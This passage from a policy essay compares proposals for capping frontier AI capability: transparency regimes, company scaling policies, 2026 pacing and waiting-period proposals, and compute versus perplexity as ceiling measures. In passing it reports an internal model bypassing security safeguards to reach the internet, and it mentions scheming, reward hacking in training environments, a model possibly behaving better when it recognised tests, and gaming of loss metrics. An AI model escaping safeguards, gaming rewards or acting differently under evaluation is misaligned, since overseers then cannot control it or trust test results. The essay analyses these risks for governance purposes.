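|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on guarded sites; outsiders see edited reports | Allowed | About 47% |
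| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Allowed | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Inspectors check only that large-scale research has stopped | Banned | None, because there is no new progress to leak |

Moving from filtered to total transparency adds only 20 percentage points to the estimated leak, since researchers who go home would take many of the ideas with them anyway. Keeping everyone on site would prevent far more leaks, but governments would then have to trust a small group of auditors who could tell the outside world almost nothing. "Plan A" recommends publication because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose this recommendation. It also concedes that companies might do less research into their own models' misbehaviour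 if they couldn't keep embarrassing results private.

### Someone still has to judge the safety case

Publication provides evidence and criticism, but officials still have to judge whether a discrepancy in declared compute is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a safety case is sound or merely persuasive. Widespread criticism would make a bad approval more embarrassing, but a government determined to go ahead could ignore it.

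"Plan A" also raises this concern. It treats poor decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying failure, and the disasters it imagines include regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate a risk because they want to succeed. It argues that officials would be in a better position than today because they could draw on a large body of independent research by people who had seen the same evidence. That seems right, but the research would improve the advice officials receive without giving them a test for when to approve the next increase in capability.

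*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would have no agreed way to settle their differences under the plan. The plan describes in detail how they would monitor compute, and how each could destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed. But a smaller disagreement, over continual learning, ends with two presidents threatening each other. The scenario's general rule is that a practice is banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results from a contest of power. It also says that no procedure is likely to suit both the US and China, since neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

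The rule about bargaining power also makes the plan more like a conditional pause, because the rule as worded keeps a training practice legal until a weighted majority considers it unsafe. National regulators would still demand safety cases, but if one accepted a weak case, the others would have to organise a ban.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left governments to handle disputes case by case. The author thought transparency and mutual deterrence would still be a large improvement on the present, and said the group would adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The essay's writer answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, but warnings about dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts who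 often disagree.

### Could regulators hold back better algorithms?

The pace of Plan A depends on stopping companies from using some of the algorithms they publish, which regulators would find much harder to check than the number of chips. A commenter in the announcement thread imagines an Indian company that, with approval from a lenient regulator, publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and European and American companies have probably copied the method before its talks with India make progress. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may be making models more inclined to scheme. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold.

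The AI Futures Project treats this as an open question and wants research on how much software progress would slow if governments restricted large experiments. If the slowdown would be too small, it suggests limiting overall compute. It accepts that such a version would be easier to enforce than its own. It estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

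Publishing research is unlikely to provide the slowdown by itself. According to another comment in the thread, someone argued to co-author Romeo Dean on a podcast that researchers like to publish, so open research might motivate them more than secrecy does. Dean reportedly found this compelling and conceded that the essential part of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Other critics would restrict publication. One fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to train a superhuman AI on modest hardware, so that limits on giant clusters would no longer help. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it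 without the other noticing. Secrecy would therefore not remove the danger. Still, the author's reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because people would still know how to use a published method after the Consortium banned it.

### Privacy and China's reasons to sign

The monitoring that would detect secret training could also expose private conversations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would have physical access to nearly all use of AI, in an economy that depends on AI. The plan permits services that keep no record of what customers ask, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run with partial privacy protection and 100 billion with none. If companies used all of these allowances, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The essay adds that the plan has no way to enforce its privacy rules, so a government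 could drop them and keep the rest of the deal.

The author who replied thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how developers train it. The author also thinks the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use went unrecorded.

The essay also doubts that China would want the deal. In the scenario, the US has a clear lead by 2029 and China fears falling further behind. The essay puts the American lead in 2026 at perhaps eight months, with China ahead in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. China's leaders might expect to catch up, or might not see an eight-month gap as decisive, and either way they would have little reason to accept such intrusive inspection. The reply concedes that this would weaken China's motive but argues that it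 would strengthen America's, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

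## How close have companies and governments come to adopting such a ceiling?

No government has adopted a ceiling that rises through certification, and no AI company has accepted one that it cannot change on its own. The nearest precedents are the tiers that companies have set for themselves since 2023, which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would also apply to their competitors.

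### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set rules for protecting a model's weights and for releasing it. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. This was a cap with certification inside one company, because work could not move to the next level until its safeguards were ready. But Anthropic judged its own readiness and could amend the policy.

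The first version had an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and more capable AI would help prevent it. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar. A footnote let Anthropic reduce its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

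The levels led Anthropic to accept extra costs for safety, but the company also decided what the levels required. In May 2025 it applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

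The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are now in the second group. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. It added that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results, and that the strictest security probably required help from governments.

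These are serious reasons, and most of them are also reasons to want a treaty. But each revision widened the circumstances in which Anthropic could go on without its planned safeguards. In under two and a half years, those circumstances expanded from a rogue state's recklessness to ordinary competition. Nobody outside the company had to agree to these changes.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. Under that framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The "critical" level was therefore a ceiling on development.

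OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, now concentrates on severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and it promised to halt development there until it had. That promise is the part of the document closest to a default cap.

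The same revision, announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Much like Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can prevent less of the harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

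Such a clause lets a developer loosen a tier's requirements without any new evidence that the technology is safe. The developer must stay stricter than its rival, so two companies that both honoured this duty could not keep undercutting each other. But a release by a third developer with no framework could still lead both to loosen their requirements. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the clause's conditions hold.

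The clause fits poorly with what OpenAI's leaders have said since. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the company's own definitions of risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, uses compute thresholds set in law. Those thresholds determine some of OpenAI's duties and the company can't change them, but none is a ceiling on capability.

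### From company policies to shared limits

Calls for a common pace grew in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the US seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

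Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed with the idea within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington's first reaction was to call it a hoax.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that same month, because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. By early October, limits on how intelligent a model may be were a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference where AI executives meet officials and non-profit groups. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes this as a new front in a debate that had mostly been about speed.

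Employees have asked for more than their companies have offered. Their petition calls for an international framework that would take the decision away from the companies, but their signatures don't bind their employers.

### OpenAI's "common limits"

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's figures for the first time, although they would help competitors see where the company stood. He also proposed a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

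OpenAI's proposal for "common limits" on training is the company proposal closest in structure to a treaty that caps capability by default, because developers would stop at an agreed level unless they met a stated condition. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the passage in full. The passage describes the condition as "a certain concrete milestone" and gives one example, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. It does not explain who would decide whether the successor was good enough.

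Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be either, or when it should start, as Stanciuc points out. He does expect new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's published figures start at about 0.99, for GPT-3.5, and its newest models score below 0.8. If developers put the first limit at 0.70, they would have at most about half as far to go as OpenAI has come since GPT-3.5. That could leave a few months or much longer, depending on how fast the figure is falling and whether the companies agreed to the limit before they reached it.

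Davidmanheim objected that companies divide text into different units, which makes a simple comparison unfair. Three OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy and that nobody was yet making a specific proposal. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that perplexity was a good enough measure. Two of the leading developers have disclosed where they stand, but neither has named a level at which it would stop.

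Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea the company's full backing on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

The first principle differs from the ceilings in the treaty drafts because it sets limits on AI relative to human capabilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as people's capabilities grow, and not only as confidence in safety grows. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, raising the ceiling would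 require people to be able to keep up with the AI, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems, as well as proof that its goals are good. Plan A does not require that people be able to keep up.

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. The commitment is strong, but outsiders can't check it, because a company could release ever more capable models and maintain each time that people were still in control. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the second principle puts the burden of proof on developers, but Downes is right that the published principles would not yet stop any particular model.

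### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a general duty to pace the frontier.

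The most concrete proposal is the "speed limit" from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator that Anthropic has let in for independent assessment, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

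Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research aimed at more capable ones, though it may use the model for safety and security work immediately. The Straits Times links the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a large commercial cost.

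A waiting period is different from a ceiling. Time alone lifts the restriction, as with the daily rise in the 2023 forum outline. After 14 days Anthropic may use the model for capability research without passing any test, whatever its evaluators have found. The waiting period also restricts only one use of the model, so the company could in principle keep training more powerful systems with the model it already has.

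That second feature explains why the expected delays are short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous generation, which is only slightly behind.

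Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities emerge could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to hold each model back for nearly six months to gain one year. Gould and Bostock's two results suggest the delay grows more slowly, since a wait about four times as long gives only about three and a half times the delay. The agency's power to lengthen the wait therefore matters more than its initial length.

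Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain, but supports the 14-day wait partly because it would give companies practice in using the technique.

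Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Because other research continues, Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more. Amodei says the delay also let staff move to security and monitoring work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

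Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a third measure, a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Unlike the 14-day wait, it ends when a result is met, but Anthropic has not published a pass mark and will judge the result itself. Anthropic has now held back both a training run and its releases, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

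Critics doubt that these measures are proportionate to the danger Amodei describes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI would take six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by twelve weeks, even if all research stopped during each wait. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but is offering to slow down.

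Amodei's fifth element comes closest to a ceiling. As Lifland quotes it, a company could not train or deploy a model above a set level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer that made those improvements could presumably proceed. Under the element on testing, the government could also block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if it judged the risk to the public unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

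Lifland supports that power but expects officials to face contested judgement calls under any process, because the science of risk assessment is so weak. The AI Futures Project would therefore rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that researchers would keep finding better algorithms under a limit on models alone. If another country stole those algorithms, he says, the company that had been holding back would probably abandon its restraint all at once.

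### What the proposals leave blank

| Proposal | Number | Test for going higher | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | None for the first limit | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers, by mutual commitment |
| Altman and Brockman's principles | None | "Sufficient safeguards", not defined | Frontier labs, through shared standards |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | None, since the wait simply ends | Anthropic |
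| Amodei's wait in law | 60 to 90 days at first | None, but the wait can grow | A qualified agency |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Not stated | Matching gains in safety and security | The government |

None of the proposals has both a number and a safety test. Two have a number, and three have some kind of safety test. OpenAI's limits and Amodei's thresholds are structured as a cap with certification, but regulators or a joint body of developers would still have to fill in the details. Most of the treaty drafts, by contrast, give specific figures. Companies have more reason than researchers to be careful about naming a number, because they may later have to stop at it.

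### What governments have agreed to

The Trump administration's main initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The White House set deadlines for the accord on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

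None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be. They could still matter for a later ceiling, because auditors with access to the companies could check safety cases. At present, auditors can examine how well a company follows its own controls, but there is no agreed capability level above which they could refuse permission.

The US and China have agreed on less. After their summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), notes that Trump gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI,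 but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

A hotline helps governments respond after something has gone wrong, but a ceiling has to apply before anyone trains the system. A shared commitment to human control could be the principle behind a ceiling, as it is in Altman and Brockman's essay, but each government can decide for itself whether a system is under control. Neither has asked the other to declare its chips or accept a limit on compute.

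The most recent proposal came from Britain on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These do not include a ceiling, though independent checks could develop into a form of certification if the members wanted one. Burnham has also indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is unlikely to test a ceiling at home first.

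A law in the US could come sooner than any treaty. Parekh notes in a second post on Amodei's essay that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz says calls for new restrictions on AI are growing there. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also supports Amodei's view that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm.

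Such a law could bind every American developer and could even contain a ceiling, but it would not bind China. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and concludes that the US would probably also need an international agreement.

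## What should the ceiling measure?

A ceiling can limit what developers put into a model, what the finished model can do, or the research that leads to the next one. The treaty drafts limit training compute because inspectors can count it. Since November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist has argued for measuring perplexity, Anthropic's for a mix of measures that includes capability tests, and members of the AI Futures Project for a limit on research. Developers could keep improving their models under any of these limits, though by different routes and at different speeds.

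### Training compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed limit in FLOP permits stronger models every year. Suppose that efficiency doubles every h months. A run of C FLOP that starts t months after the limit takes effect then achieves as much as a larger run would have achieved with the original methods:

effective compute = C × 2^(t/h)

An older published estimate puts h, the time efficiency gains take to double a run's effective compute, at 8 months. At that rate, a run at the limit has ten times the effective compute after about 27 months, since a tenfold increase is roughly 3.3 doublings. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which makes h about 7.6 months and shortens the period to 25 months. To keep a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of that period.

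Both estimates predate 2026, and h has probably fallen since, because AI now does part of the research. If h were 4 months, the limit would become ten times looser in just over 13 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates gains in software efficiency by comparing models' capability scores with the compute used to train them. A treaty body could use the same method to update h, but it would need training compute figures that most companies keep secret.

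Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a 4 December statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These include some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less compute. California's and New York's AI safety laws both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10²⁵. Aguirre's example ceiling of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of these models.

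Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. But inspectors could learn little about a model's capability from the total for one run.

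This complicates treaties that rely on finding large clusters. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that "Plan A" would publish algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to use them. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. A reply notes that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

At full speed, 10,000 H100s need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s need about 200 years, so the smallest hidden clusters can't yet be used to evade a treaty. But if training became ten times more efficient, 1,000 H100s could do in 117 days what 10,000 do now. Efficiency gains therefore shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find as fast as they loosen the ceiling.

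Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the count even less reliable. If inspectors count only the small model's training, a developer can copy abilities from a competitor's model, or from one that predates the treaty, with little training counted. The 2023 forum outline's wider count would cover data that a company generates on purpose, but a developer can't know how much text on the web came from AI, or how much training went into the models that wrote it.

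Post-training is easier to include, since it runs on the same chips and the treaty only has to specify that it counts. Compute used at run time is harder, because a model's owner can get better answers after training by letting the model reason for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains how to read charts of this effect. Their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute, and a steady upward line can mean that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. The gains are real but require a lot of compute, and a limit on speed like Aguirre's would restrain them.

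### The case for perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ) )

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The expression in brackets is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

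Pachocki regards a language model as a compressor, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. In his view, pretraining produces the intelligence and later methods mostly harness it. If so, perplexity tracks the intelligence that a ceiling is meant to limit, including gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP count leaves out. Unlike benchmarks, perplexity has no maximum score for models to reach. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and might use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

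Pachocki's evidence is the order in which abilities appeared in OpenAI's own models, which 杨 (2026) lists in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. Fluent conversation appeared at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, with GPT-3.5, and efficient step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, with GPT-4. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began solving one long-standing open problem after another. Pachocki extrapolates from these levels to the window between 0.68 and 0.70, though he can't name the capabilities that will appear there. He also expects that in that window current alignment audits will work less well and models will become better at recognising tests.

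OpenAI may be close to the window. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model has a log-perplexity of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter the window about two and a half months after that model and reach the bottom of the window after four months. At the earlier rate, entering the window would take roughly a year and a half.

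These dates are uncertain because the recent rate covers less than a year and OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

It is harder to know what a model can do at a given level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki concedes that text has some unpredictability no model can remove, and that nobody knows how much. Close to that minimum, a very small fall in perplexity could bring a large gain in ability, so equal changes to the ceiling would not add equal amounts of risk.

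### Kaplan's objections

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The paper's examples compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
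|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz makes the same point over a longer period, saying that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although they are almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's level of pretraining would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI did until late 2025, including the shift to reasoning models.

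Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, it could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Neither change would necessarily make the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't complain. Kaplan argues that making a finished model look weak on capability tests is harder, because the company would have to either sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

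In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how perplexity can fail to reflect capability. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, because they could read the training code and data and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues also describe cases where it is unclear whether a company is cheating, such as when it switches to predicting several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most other measures.

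The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan supports the objection with an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

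This evidence is weaker than that for the other two objections. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when it noticed the test. Better pretraining also creates a safety problem, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well. Even if he is right about the relative dangers, a treaty could limit reinforcement learning as well.

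### Comparing companies that use different tokens

The losses in the table can be compared only within one company. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Part of the difference comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, with a total −ln p of 300 over the page. If the first company's tokeniser splits the page into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the second company's splits it into 400, its log-perplexity is 0.75. A rule barring models with a log-perplexity below 0.8 would therefore bar only the second company's model. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted rule would work against Anthropic.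 A company could also change its score by changing its tokeniser's vocabulary, as *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out.

The remedy is to divide by something no company controls, such as the number of characters. In the example, both models then get the same score. The inspectors would also need a shared text that no developer had trained on, and Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could produce one fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret and change regularly, because a developer who obtained it could train a model to predict it badly.

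Even a fair comparison of perplexity can rank models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. If two models are close to a ceiling set by perplexity, the less accurate one could therefore count as over it and the more accurate one as under it.

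### How much would a perplexity cap slow progress?

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but not how fast it usually rises. Ivanov estimated this rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. He included every reasoning model with an Epoch Capabilities Index score and an available base model (the version before post-training), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The resulting 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

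Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for tokenisers, on text that appeared after every model's training data ended. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. In this formula, among models with equal perplexity, the score rises by 6.9 points for each later year of release, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

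The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this ratio also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Models would still gain nearly 14 points in two years under the cap, about as much as the best open-weight models now gain in one year.

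Ivanov got similar results for web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, testing three datasets of each. This partly answers critics who thought OpenAI's curve might reflect only a growing emphasis on code. Restricting the analysis to one company's models could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold under an actual cap. The 19 models come from developers who were free to improve pretraining and post-training together. Developers under a cap would put their money and researchers into whatever the cap did not restrict, so post-training might advance faster than it did in the sample. But some gains from post-training might run out without better base models. Ivanov does not claim to know how likely the trend is to transfer to closed models, and he leaves aside the possibility that companies would inflate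 their models' perplexity.

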